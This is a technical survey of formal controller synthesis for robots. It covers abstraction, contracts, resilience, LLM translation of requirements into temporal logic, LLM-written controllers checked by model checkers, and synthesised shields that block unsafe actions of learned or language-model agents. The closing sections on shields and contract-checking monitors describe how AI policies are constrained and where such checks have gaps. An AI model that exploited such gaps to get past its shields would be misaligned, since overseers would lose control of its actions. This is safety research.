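Engineers obtain the discrete model by abstraction, which groups continuous states into a finite number of cells. In the simplest method that Yin and colleagues describe, cell borders lie where a proposition in the specification switches between true and false, so every proposition has one truth value throughout each cell. For spaces with straight walls, algorithms can also divide the floor into triangles and compute directions of travel that lead a robot from each triangle into a chosen neighbour.

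Dividing the floor into cells works well for a robot that can drive in any direction at once. For a heavy vehicle, the cells also have to distinguish speeds and headings, and their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, covering the positions on the floor takes 10,000 cells, and adding speed and heading raises this to 100 million.

The finished model has to meet a simulation condition with two parts:

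1. A proposition is true of the robot exactly when it is true in the robot's current cell.
2. For every action that the model allows in a cell, a low-level controller can carry out the action from anywhere in that cell. Whatever the disturbances, the robot ends up in one of the cells that the model lists as outcomes, and it passes through no others on the way.

Suppose the condition holds and the robot starts in a cell that the model allows. Its first action ends in a cell that the model lists, so the discrete controller has a next move, and the same is true of every later action. The cells the robot visits therefore form a run of the model, and the solver has already proved that all such runs satisfy the specification. When actions can have several outcomes, control theorists call this relation between the robot and the model an alternating simulation.

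The model may list outcomes that the physical system never produces. These extra outcomes can make a controller harder to find, but they cannot make a wrong controller look right. They do weaken the other half of the theorem, because the robot might still be able to do the task when a coarse model is unrealisable, and a finer model might yield a controller that does it.

### A robot that cannot leave B in time

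Suppose B is 3 metres wide, a step lasts 2 seconds and the robot drives at 1 metre per second. In the model, a robot in B can always reach C in one step. But a robot at the edge nearest to A covers only 2 metres and is still in B when the step ends. The simulation condition fails because the model does not list B as an outcome of "go to C". A controller synthesised from this model may send the robot into B when B is free, and if people arrive one step later, the robot will still be in their way.

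If the engineer adds the missing outcome, the robot becomes the slower robot from the earlier game, which can stay safe only by never entering B. The engineer can get a better result with a finer abstraction, by dividing B into three one-metre strips and having the robot wait right at the edge of B and always stop in the middle strip. If we treat the robot as a point, it is then at most 2 metres from either end of B, so it can always leave in one step.

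The finer model still leaves out what happens between steps. If people walk onto B one second after the robot starts to leave, they share the crossing with it for up to a second, although the model contains no violation at either end of the step. The robot takes up to 2 seconds to enter B and up to 2 more to leave. People walking at 1.5 metres per second cover 6 metres in those 4 seconds, so the robot should enter only when nobody is within 6 metres of B. The engineer can arrange this by having the camera set occ to true whenever anyone is that close. But the assumption □◇¬occ then requires the whole surrounding area to clear again and again, which may not happen at a busy crossing.

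Alice's near-collision came from a similar mismatch, between the path that the planner chose and the turns that the steering controller would carry out.

### Safety in the motion layer, progress in the planner

Controllers that work directly on continuous motion can take over enforcing part of the safety condition. Tumova and colleagues describe control barrier functions, which are functions h of the robot's state that are at least zero wherever the robot is safe. The controller may choose only commands that keep h from falling faster than a rate α(h), which shrinks to zero at the border of the safe region, where h = 0. For a robot that must wait outside B, the engineer could take h = d, the distance to B in metres, and α(h) = 0.5h. The robot may then approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 20 centimetres away, and never crosses the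 border.

A program can apply such a filter to every command, changing it as little as possible. But the filter also changes how the robot responds to the planner, whose predictions depend on that response. Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026), in *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, avoid this by filtering the target that the planner sends to the motion layer instead of the commands to the motors. Their framework, published in May, gives each layer its own contract:

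| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, which acts once per sampling period | Its prediction of the next measurement is off by at most ε_E. | Successive targets differ by at most a fixed amount, and the system approaches the goal to within a distance that depends on ε_E. |
| Motion layer, which acts continuously | Disturbances stay within a known bound, and successive targets differ by at most the fixed amount. | The system never leaves the safe set, and at the end of each period it is close to the target. |

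The motion layer's safety guarantee depends only on disturbances staying within their bound, so it holds whatever targets the planner sends. Progress depends on both layers, because the planner's predictions are accurate only if the motion layer follows those targets.

A component called a reference governor enforces safety. It compares a measure V of the current tracking error with a threshold Γ, the largest value of V for which all limits are certain to hold at the current target. The governor moves the target towards the planner's choice at a speed proportional to Γ − V. When V reaches Γ, the governor stops moving the target, and the tracking error shrinks until V is below Γ and the target can move again. This works if the disturbances are too weak to keep V at Γ.

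The main theorem states that the whole system is always safe and eventually gets within a chosen distance of its goal, under these conditions:

- Each layer meets its contract, and the system starts in a state that satisfies the initial assumptions.
- The planner always has a feasible plan.
- Each layer's guarantees imply what the other assumes about it.
- The sampling period is at least as long as the motion layer needs to settle.

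The layers rely on each other, but the target for each period depends only on the measurement at the start of that period, so the proof can go through the periods one by one, as in the argument about the two cars on a narrow road. The printed proof bounds the distance to the goal only at the sampling instants, although the definition of progress covers all later times. To close this gap, an engineer also has to limit how far the system can drift within one period.

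Takayama and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated power supply, with a supercapacitor to absorb fast fluctuations and a battery that had to reach a target charge. The voltage stayed between 400.0 and 400.3 volts, within the limits of 380 and 420. V peaked at 5.73, while Γ never fell below 12.1. The motion layer settled in about 0.23 seconds, within both the calculated limit of 0.43 seconds and the sampling period of 0.5 seconds. The battery reached its target charge after about 3.8 seconds.

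This was an easy test, since the voltage started only 0.3 volts off target and the controller knew in advance how the load would change. The planner also predicted the supercapacitor's charge poorly, so the limits on stored charge were soft and the guarantee did not cover them. The theorem covers only settling at one fixed goal, which is not enough for a robot that shuttles between cells. An engineer could apply the theorem to each move and let a synthesised controller choose the order of the moves.

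### Actions of unknown duration

The condition on the sampling period requires a known limit on how long a move takes. Opening a door or picking up an item may have no known limit. The controller can then wait for a report that the action has ended, as the FlexBE supervisors do. The engineer assumes that this report eventually arrives.

This ensures progress, apart from the loopholes that the household robot's supervisors used, but the safety conditions also have to hold throughout the action. If the robot's wheels slip on a wet crossing, it may be in B for any number of steps, and people may arrive during any of those steps. As with the slower robot, the engineer has to assume that people stay off B while the robot is there, or install a barrier that keeps them off.

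Software has the same problem. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a system in which an AI agent must prove that each payment, booking or other action respects an agreed contract before taking it. They count any pause as part of the action, so the model has to allow for everything that can change during it. If that makes the guarantee false, they suggest limiting the length of pauses or using a protection that outlasts them, such as a lease that expires unless the system renews it.

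A robot can use a similar device, a timer that takes over if the control program stops responding. At the crossing, the timer must not simply switch off the motors, because the robot may be standing in B. The engineer's first hand-written rule had the same flaw.

### Sensing errors and probabilities

In a worst-case model, a sensing error is another move by the environment. If the camera may report that B is free when people are in it, the environment can produce this error every time, so the robot can never safely enter. False alarms do less harm because they only make the robot wait. Engineers can therefore set the detector to report people even on weak evidence. Safety then depends less on the camera's accuracy, but the robot can make progress only if the camera reports a free crossing infinitely often.

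Even a cautious detector will sometimes miss someone. If engineers can estimate how often, they can require a condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε instead of with certainty. If the condition must always hold, that probability falls as the run gets longer. Suppose the robot drives into an occupied B on one crossing in 10,000, independently each time. The probability that this never happens in n crossings is 0.9999ⁿ, which is 37% for 10,000 crossings (about a week's work at one per minute) and zero for an endless run. To be 99% sure of a week without such an event, engineers need an error rate of about one in a million crossings.

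The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A dirty lens can cause the same error on every crossing until someone cleans it.

A robot can reduce uncertainty about its position by choosing where to go. In belief-space planning, the planner works with a probability distribution over the robot's possible positions. Tumova and colleagues describe a simulated robot that measures its position accurately in light areas and poorly in dark ones. The planner maximised the margin by which the robot satisfied limits on its risk of hitting obstacles, so it favoured routes where the robot could localise itself well. A second specification told the robot to stay in one region until its position estimate was good enough, and to drive slowly whenever the estimate was poor.

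### Disturbances and margins

Engineers often don't know the probabilities of disturbances such as wind, currents or slippery floors, but they can measure how strong a disturbance the system withstands. The robustness value of signal temporal logic measures how far one recorded run is from violating the specification, but not how the system responds to disturbances. In *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025) instead use resilience, the largest ε such that the system meets its specification under every sequence of disturbances of size at most ε. If the system fails even without disturbances, its resilience is zero.

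Suppose the robot waits half a metre from B for ten steps and may be pushed by as much as ε metres at each step. If nothing corrects its position, the pushes can total 10ε metres, so its resilience is 0.05 metres per step. If a controller halves the deviation at every step, the total stays below 2ε metres and the resilience rises to about 0.25 metres per step.

Tumova and colleagues apply the same idea to an underwater vehicle, whose designers may not know how strong the currents will be. No plan works if they overestimate the currents too much, and they may lose the vehicle if they underestimate them. The algorithm therefore finds the control strategy that tolerates the largest disturbances, and the operators compare this limit with conditions in the water before they launch.

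Monir and colleagues use resilience to compute contracts between coupled systems. The first system's resilience limits how much the second may affect it, and this limit becomes an extra safety condition for the second. The second system's resilience then yields a condition for the first, and the algorithm repeats this until the conditions no longer change. If the algorithm stops, the contracts are correct, and their assumptions are the weakest of the form "the influence never exceeds ε".

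For example, two robots carry a beam, and each has to stay within 10 centimetres of its path. At each step, a robot's deviation halves but also picks up a share c of its partner's deviation. Over a long run, each robot can tolerate an influence of about 5 centimetres per step. If c is 0.4, a partner that stays within its 10 centimetres adds at most 4, so the contracts are compatible without tighter limits. If c is 0.8, the partner has to stay within 6.25 centimetres. With that tighter limit, the partner can tolerate an influence of only about 3.1 centimetres per step, so the first robot has to stay within 3.9, and the limits keep shrinking towards zero. No useful contract exists, because a deviation that both robots share grows by 30% at every step.

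### The specification and the world

Probabilities and margins still describe only whether the robot meets its specification, not whether people at the crossing are safe. Ciliberto and colleagues divide the argument linking the specification to safety into two conditions. Let w be the real situation, s the system's record of it, and ρ(w, s) the statement that the record correctly describes the situation.

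**Fidelity** means that the record stays correct while the system runs. At the crossing, this depends on what occ means. "The last camera image showed nobody near B" stays true after someone walks up, but "nobody is near B" does not. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise distinguish a record that a hotel confirmed a booking from a claim that the booking is still valid.

**Adequacy** means that obeying the contract is enough for safety. If C(s) says that the record complies with the contract, then

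ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) → Safe(w).

The crossing robot can fail this condition even with perfect sensors. If it carries a long plank, it can obey "never in B while B is occupied" by staying in cell A and still hit someone in B with the plank.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the world stays safe if both conditions hold and the proof checker, the models of the tools and the program that executes the actions all work as described. Their system is for software agents, but the two conditions apply equally to a robot. A proof can sometimes establish adequacy for a given definition of Safe, but people have to decide whether the definition captures what they want. In one of their examples, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent can satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip.

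### What engineers have to trust

The guarantee for the physical robot depends on several parts:

| Part | What has to be true at the crossing | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A robot that obeys it does not endanger people. | Look for permitted behaviour that nobody wants. |
| Discrete model | It lists every possible outcome of every move. | Analyse the robot's motion from every point in each cell. |
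| Motors and low-level controllers | The robot leaves B within the time that the model allows. | Time every crossing. |
| Sensors | They detect everyone within 6 metres of B. | Compare them with a second, different sensor. |
| Synthesis tool | Its controller wins the game in the model. | Run a separate model checker on the controller. |
| Generated code and computer | The program makes the controller's moves on time. | Test every entry of the controller's table on the robot's computer. |

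The synthesis tool is one of the easier parts to check. A solver is a large program and may contain errors, but engineers can check the controller it produces with an independent model checker. If the solver reports that no controller exists, they can check its counter-strategy instead. Ciliberto and colleagues divide the work similarly, with an agent that searches for a proof by any method and a small, trusted program that checks it.

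The generated code can fail in ways the model does not show. In the model, the controller reads each input once per step. A program that reads the camera separately for each rule may find B free when it checks the rule for waiting and occupied when it checks the rule for entering. Neither rule then applies, and the motors may continue with the previous command.

Some low-level controllers, especially neural networks, are too complex to analyse fully. For these, engineers can use falsification, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes as a search for an input that makes the system violate its specification. Falsification is good at finding errors, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are none.

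### Do the proofs mislead?

Critics object that people take "provably safe" to describe the robot, although the proof is about a model. Ciliberto and colleagues cite Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that no proof can connect the model to the world. Bugs found in verified software suggest that this matters in practice. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three distributed computer systems that their developers had formally verified. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

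Synthesis adds a danger because a solver can return any controller that wins the game, including one that wins only because of an error in the model. A proof that the robot cannot hit anyone may also lead engineers to test the robot less or remove a safety margin that the proof does not require.

Defenders reply that a hand-written controller also depends on assumptions, which its engineer often doesn't write down. The engineer who first patched the crossing rules also needed people to leave B free at the right moments, but didn't state this in the rules. Once the assumptions are explicit, engineers can deal with each one separately. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest proving an assumption, making a named party responsible for it, reducing the risk with tests or monitoring, or openly accepting the risk. If part of the system changes, engineers can use the list of assumptions to find which guarantees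 need a new review.

The reply is convincing for assumptions about measurable quantities, provided the monitor has some margin. If the proof allows the robot 2 seconds to leave B and the monitor raises an alarm at 1.8, engineers can repair a worn motor before the assumption fails. A monitor that reports people stepping onto B while the robot is there warns too late. The system also needs a safe response to an alarm. In the framework by Takayama and colleagues, a planner that can no longer find a plan repeats its last target, which keeps the system safe but pauses progress.

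Monitoring helps much less with adequacy. If the specification covers only people and the camera detects only people, a dog on the crossing violates no assumption and triggers no alarm. Engineers have to find such omissions by watching the robot at work and asking the people who use the crossing.

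## Language models as writers of specifications and controllers

People who use the crossing every day may know that a dog sometimes runs across it, but few could add this to a temporal-logic specification. A language model, which generates text or code in reply to a written prompt, can do some of the writing for them. Researchers have used language models to translate plain-language requirements into temporal logic, to propose rules for a stated goal, and to write the controller itself. Mistakes in a controller are much easier to catch than mistakes in a specification, because a model checker can compare a controller with its specification, but no program can check whether a specification matches what somebody had in mind.

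### Translating requirements into formulas

The usual method is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains instructions, a few sentences with their correct formulas, and the new requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models two such examples and 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times and explained which phrase each part of the formula came from. After judging all 450 formulas by hand, they concluded that general-purpose models can be useful for this translation without special training.

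One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If three of a model's five attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.6 and pass@3 is 1, because any three of the five must include a correct one. The higher figure is only useful to a user who can recognise the correct formula among the attempts.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, ran a much larger test with 1,475 formulas. They generated most of these at random, turned them into English by fixed rules, and had language models paraphrase the results. A program then checked whether each translation back into a formula was logically equivalent to the original. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 67%. Three other models scored between 47% and 59%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became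 longer and their temporal operators more deeply nested.

Random formulas with up to 80 symbols are harder than most robot tasks. Problems in some of the English paraphrases also lowered the scores. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. But even on an earlier benchmark with shorter formulas, the two best models reached only 69% to 76%.

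### Typical errors

Models rarely produce a formula that a parser would reject. The translation system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed output in 93.7% of cases, but the output had the right meaning in only 27.8%. The older general-purpose models in the same comparison, such as GPT-4o, did worse on both measures.

Many errors concern timing that a sentence only implies. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. It was good at finding the propositions but often combined them wrongly. In one case its formula required an output to be set as soon as the system entered a certain mode, which was not part of the requirement.

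A model also has to connect words with the system's actual signals. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier system, Lang2LTL, chose the right temporal operators every time in three test domains. When the signals had to be right as well, its accuracy dropped to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue, and 39% for a warehouse. At the crossing, "people are on the crossing" should refer to the signal for anyone within 6 metres of B. If the model picks a signal that covers only people inside B, the formula looks correct, but the robot may enter just before someone steps on.

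Some requirements are too unclear for anyone to translate. *LTLGuard* (2026), which tests small open models, reports a benchmark sentence so garbled that its meaning was unclear even when read alongside the reference formula.

Synthesis exposes some of these errors, mainly those that make a specification too strong. Suppose a model translates "after reaching C, return to A" as □(inC → ○inA). The robot cannot move two cells in one step, so the solver reports that the specification is unrealisable, and the engineer investigates. The solver does not report errors that make a specification too weak. If the model translates "visit A and C again and again" as ◇inA ∧ ◇inC, the solver returns a controller that makes the robot cross once and park in C.

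### How users check a translation

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey, warns that if a formula is wrong, a model checker can pass an unsafe plan and so give false assurance. The survey found no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks, and it lists proving a translation correct as an open problem. For now, a person has to check that the formula matches what was intended, and researchers have tried several ways to help people who do not read temporal logic do this.

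- **Matching fragments.** Newcomb and Ochoa describe nl2spec, a tool that lists which part of the sentence became which part of the formula. The user can correct one pair without rewriting the rest.
- **Translating back.** In the pipeline by Bayat and colleagues, a program turns the formula back into English by fixed rules, and the user has to confirm this sentence before synthesis begins. A language model adds an explanation, but the user's approval applies only to the rule-based sentence. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that misread the requirement could repeat the same misreading in its explanation.
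- **Drawing a timeline.** Another tool, ltl2timeline, shows when each proposition has to hold.

A back-translation is accurate but can be hard to read. For the robot that parks in C, it would read something like "eventually the robot is in A, and eventually the robot is in C". Many users would accept this, because the missing "always" is easy to overlook. They would be more likely to object if they saw the robot cross once and then stay in C.

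### Learning from recorded runs

Some methods therefore start from examples of behaviour. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1Mine, which uses a constraint solver instead of a language model to learn specifications from runs labelled good or bad. The GR(1) form determines where the temporal operators go, so the tool only has to fill in the conditions. It tries single variables first, then longer combinations. In an acceptable solution, every good run that meets the assumptions also meets the guarantees, and every bad run meets the assumptions but breaks a guarantee.

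Kouteili and colleagues tested the tool on 120 known specifications, using 20 good and 20 bad runs for each and a three-minute limit. They compared it with ATLAS, a general LTL learner, which they also ran with a simple GR(1) template.

| Source of the runs | GR1Mine | ATLAS | ATLAS with GR(1) template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GR(1) specifications | 60 | 33 | 22 |
| 60 other LTL specifications | 38 | 18 | 1 |

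All 98 formulas from GR1Mine were realisable, compared with 39 of the 51 from unrestricted ATLAS. In one case ATLAS required a certain request to arrive eventually, which no controller can guarantee because the environment sends the requests. GR1Mine avoids this mistake by allowing only the controller's own variables in recurring goals. But this restriction also excludes useful goals such as □◇(inC ∨ occ), the weakened guarantee for a crossing that people may block forever.

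The table counts formulas that separate the good runs from the bad ones, whether or not they match the original specification. Suppose the good run at the crossing repeats A, B, C, B forever, and in the bad run the robot parks in A. The goal □◇inC separates the two, but so does □◇inB, which a robot can meet by moving back and forth between A and B. And if no bad run shows the robot in B at the same time as people, the tool can separate the runs without the safety condition. The engineer has to produce such bad runs in simulation, and so has to think of the danger first.

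### Asking the user

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner for LTLf, a temporal logic over finite runs, that gets the examples it lacks by querying the user. The learner keeps every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels so far. It then computes a run on which its current hypothesis and another remaining formula disagree, and queries the user on whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas. If no such run exists, the two are equivalent and the learner drops the other formula without a query.

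The example is a robot that must deliver each object before picking up the next. At one point the learner's hypothesis requires only that a delivery follow every pickup. The learner presents the run "pickup, pickup, delivery" to the user, who rejects it, and the learner discards the hypothesis. Given a plain-language hint that a delivery should follow a pickup, the learner finds the right formula after 16 labelled runs, compared with 20 without the hint.

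The learner found all 36 target formulas when it compared its hypothesis with every rival. It needed about 16 labelled runs on average when any sequence of events was possible, and about 12 in simulated environments. A version that compared only three rivals per round usually needed slightly fewer, but it often stopped too early, in up to half of the runs in simulated environments.

Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints did not harm the full comparison when they only changed the order of the rival formulas, but when the learner used them to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

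These results come from a simulated user that never mislabels a run. The hints were ready-made formulas, so Roy and Huang did not test whether a language model could translate real answers. The targets had at most seven symbols, and the learner was given their size to within one. The learned formula does not separate assumptions from guarantees, so an engineer still has to decide what the controller is responsible for.

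### Proposing rules for a goal

Rehan and colleagues begin one step earlier, with a goal such as merging into heavy traffic, and ask a language model what would achieve it. A human expert supplies the goal and a list of principles. The list combines formalised German traffic rules with facts about friction and braking, and Rehan and colleagues extended both parts with ChatGPT. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then carried out four steps:

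1. It split the goal into causes, which are conditions that together could bring the goal about.
2. It merged causes that overlapped.
3. It translated each cause into first-order logic, which can make statements about all vehicles x.
4. It judged which causes are necessary for the goal and which smallest combinations are sufficient.

A verification engine is then supposed to check that the rules are well formed, do not contradict existing rules, and preserve the required safety properties. Rehan and colleagues suggest using the Z3 solver for this but report no results from the engine.

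| | Merge into heavy traffic | Keep a constant speed on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| Causes proposed | 8 | 8 |
| Causes left after removing overlaps | 4 | 6 |
| Judged necessary one at a time | 2 | 3 |
| Minimal necessary sets | 4, with one cause each | 3, with one cause each |
| Minimal sufficient sets | 1, with all four causes | 2, with four causes each |

The four causes for merging are an attentive driver in control, a safe and lawful speed, enough distance from other vehicles, and a clear path. The model first labelled the last two unnecessary. When it removed causes from the full set, it reported that the goal fails if either of those two is missing. Rehan and colleagues take this as a sign that some causes matter only in combination. But the second result also identifies each cause as necessary on its own, so the model gave two different answers to the same question.

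The highway results are also doubtful. Both sufficient sets include an attentive driver, a lawful speed and enough tyre friction. One also includes a road without obstacles, and the other includes traffic conditions that do not change suddenly. Under the second set, a car can keep a constant speed even if an obstacle lies in its path.

The translations into logic lose much of the meaning. The model translated "driver maintains control of the vehicle" into a formula in which a vehicle does not collide if it keeps safe distances in front and behind and does not change lane. It translated "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" into a formula in which distances are safe whenever traffic is not dense. The second formula does not cover heavy traffic, which is the focus of the scenario. Neither formula specifies what the car should do, so an engineer would still have to derive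 a controller from them.

A solver could take over step 4. Let P stand for the principles, g for the goal and c₁ to cₖ for some causes, all written as logical formulas. The causes are sufficient if P ∧ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₖ implies g, and a cause c is necessary if P ∧ g ∧ ¬c is contradictory. Rehan and colleagues instead had the language model do this step in plain sentences, because they found that models reason better in that form. Every reported finding therefore depends on the model's judgement. Running the verification engine would help with contradictions, but the formula about light traffic could still pass because it contradicts nothing.

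### Writing the controller

A language model can also replace the solver. In *Natural Synthesis* (May 2026), the model receives a formal specification from SYNTCOMP, the competition between synthesis tools, and returns a program in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. If the model classifies the specification as unrealisable, it writes a counter-strategy for the environment instead. A model checker then tries to verify the program within ten minutes. If the checker finds a run that violates the specification, the model receives that run and repairs its program, up to twice.

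One specification describes a detector that must signal when all 27 clients have finished. The model's program stores one bit per client, which allows 134 million combinations, but it is under 20 lines long because it treats all clients alike. This compactness probably explains part of the method's success, since the model never has to write out the states of the game.

| System | Solved at first attempt | Solved after up to two repairs |
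|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt, winner of the 2025 competition | 1,297 | – |
| SemML, runner-up | 1,295 | – |

The results in the table are out of 1,586 specifications. The two solvers had an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory per specification. Both models used their highest reasoning setting, in which they write long intermediate steps before answering. Without these steps, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications.

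### Why an earlier comparison favoured the solver

Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion with benchmarks from the same competition. The setups differ in almost every respect:

| | Egolf and colleagues | *Natural Synthesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 433, all marked realisable | 1,586, realisable or not |
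| Best model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Reasoning | medium, with a cap on output length | highest setting |
| Attempts | one | up to three, with feedback |
| Output language | SMV, a model checker's input format | Verilog |
| Time for the solver | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time for the model | 10 minutes, including the check | 10 minutes for each check |
| Solved by the model | 229 (53%) | 1,467 (92%) |
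| Solved by ltlsynt | 396 (91%) | 1,297 (82%) |

*Natural Synthesis* lists the earlier GPT-5 result as 229 out of 1,586, but GPT-5 attempted only 433, so the figure greatly understates its success rate on those it attempted.

Feedback from the model checker explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5 solved 1,287 specifications with medium reasoning and a single attempt, almost as many as ltlsynt. The highest reasoning setting added 105, and the two rounds of repair added 75. Most of the gap must therefore come from the newer model, the output language, the cap on length or the choice of specifications, but no experiment separates these.

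The output language clearly matters, since GPT-5 solved 229 specifications when Egolf and colleagues asked it for SMV but 150 when they asked for a list of logic gates. The cap also limited GPT-5, which reached it in 72 of the SMV cases. The choice of specifications may have helped the solver, because a specification is more likely to be labelled "realisable" if existing tools can solve it.

Egolf and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It could retry for ten minutes but received no feedback. It solved 50 specifications and often repeated the same wrong answer. GPT-5 roughly matched the specialised tools in three other kinds of program synthesis, so its weakness in March was specific to temporal logic.

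The solver ltlsynt is still faster than GPT-5 on problems it can handle. It took 4.6 seconds on average for the specifications it solved, and GPT-5 took 107. Egolf and colleagues recommend running both in parallel, since each solved some specifications that the other did not. *Natural Synthesis* adds support for this. On 57 specifications with especially large parameters, such as the number of clients, each solver solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 41 on average.

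### What a verdict proves

If the model checker accepts a controller, engineers can trust it as much as one from a solver, however the language model produced it. The checker covers every input sequence, so it gives the same guarantee as the solver's soundness theorem. The benchmarks are public, so the language model's training data may include similar solutions. That would make its success rate a poor guide to new problems, but the accepted controllers would still be correct.

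The guarantee has the same limits, so a controller can still pass by making an assumption fail. The engineer also has to trust the programs that convert the specification and the controller into the checker's input format.

A machine that gets stuck has no infinite runs, so it trivially satisfies every LTL formula. Egolf and colleagues used a checker setting that rules this out. They also confirmed that the accepted controllers always respond the same way to the same inputs.

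When a language model fails to find a correct controller, the specification may still be realisable. The model may have reached its length limit, made a mistake or written a correct program that the checker could not verify in time. Even a hundred rejected controllers would not prove the specification unrealisable, because each violating run rules out only the controller that produced it. A solver can prove that no controller exists if it completes its search, but not if it times out.

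A language model can prove that no controller satisfies a specification by supplying a counter-strategy for the environment. The model checker must confirm that the environment satisfies every assumption and that the specification fails in every run, whatever the controller does. On its first attempt, GPT-5.5 produced accepted counter-strategies for 752 specifications and accepted controllers for 640.

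This counts as a proof only if the environment moves in the right order. In the crossing game, people move before the robot does. If the counter-strategy let people move after the robot, they could step onto B exactly when the robot enters, which would defeat even the controllers that the solver has proved correct. The prompt printed in *Natural Synthesis* does not specify this order. If the checker did not enforce it either, some of the 752 specifications may be realisable after all.

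### Controllers for any number of clients

*Natural Synthesis* also asks for programs that work for any number of clients. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 38 of 57 such tasks, in the weaker sense that the model checker tested each program only for particular numbers of clients, up to the largest in the competition. Maderbacher and Bloem's method for the windy track returns a program only with a proof for all values. A language model could also propose programs for that kind of proof, but *Natural Synthesis* does not try this.

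### From plain language to a checked controller

*Natural Synthesis* gave Gemini 3.1 Pro English descriptions of the same 57 tasks, with the parameters set to their largest values. The model translated the descriptions into formal specifications and then wrote controllers for them. The figures are averages over three runs.

On average, about 9 of the 57 translations were provably equivalent to the hand-written specification and about 9 were provably different. Another 13 still had syntax errors after three attempts, and the equivalence check timed out on the remaining 26. A translation that differs from the hand-written specification is not always wrong, since the English may allow more than one reading.

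The controllers did better than one would expect from these numbers. Thirty of them satisfied the hand-written specification, and the average rose to about 32 when the model skipped the formal specification and worked directly from the English. Models can evidently follow a description that they cannot formalise correctly. But a model checker needs a formal specification to check a controller against, and an engineer who begins with plain language has no hand-written one.

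Such an engineer would have to check the controller against the language model's own translation. About 34 controllers passed that check, but only about 26 of them also passed the check against the hand-written specification. For the other eight or so, the model checker's result shows only that the controller is consistent with the language model's interpretation of the task.

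## Synthesised shields for learned and language-model agents

If a language model writes a controller in advance, a model checker can examine the program before it runs. A neural network trained by trial and error, or a language model that chooses each action at run time, is usually too large to analyse this way. Engineers can instead place a small synthesised component, called a shield, between such a policy and its environment. The shield passes on safe actions and blocks or replaces the rest.

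### From the safe set to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety specification and a coarse model of the agent's environment. They combine the two into a game and compute its largest safe set W. In state s with next input i, the shield allows the actions

{ a : input i and action a lead from s to a state in W }.

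At the crossing, this shield blocks the same moves as the most permissive supervisor:

| Robot's cell | B at the next step | Policy proposes | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | free | enter B | enter B |
| A | occupied | enter B | stay in A |
| B | free | stay in B | stay in B |
| B | occupied | stay in B | go to A or C |
| C | occupied | enter B | stay in C |

A shield can also act before the policy, by giving it a list of allowed actions. A shield that acts afterwards has to replace any unsafe action the policy chooses. If the crossing shield always does this by sending the robot back to A, a policy that freezes when people arrive will behave like the hand-written retreat rule, and the robot may never reach C. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy rank its actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

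The shield can block an action well before it would cause a violation. In one of their examples, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and an open valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow starting at 94 could bring the tank to 100. Likewise, a shield for the slower crossing robot never lets it enter B.

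Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the agent safe during and after training, whatever the policy proposes, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if an environment that fits the model could then cause a violation no matter what the agent did next. The shield has to stay in place after training because the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions.

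### Keeping the goal within reach

A safety shield does not make the robot reach C, since staying in A is always allowed. It may also permit a move that puts the goal out of reach. Suppose a parking bay beside A has a kerb that the robot cannot climb back over. If the robot enters the bay, it is safe there forever but can never visit A or C again.

The GR(1) winning set excludes the bay, because the robot cannot meet its recurring goals from there. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses this set for its shield, so the agent can still reach its goals from every state it visits, although nothing forces it to. The paper's printed formula for permitted moves checks only the step conditions, so it would let the robot into the bay. An implementation must also check that the next state is in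 the winning set.

The main aim is to update the shield when an assumption fails. In the first test, a mine pump must run after high water and stop after methane, because pumping in methane risks an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks a guarantee, so the shield can allow none.

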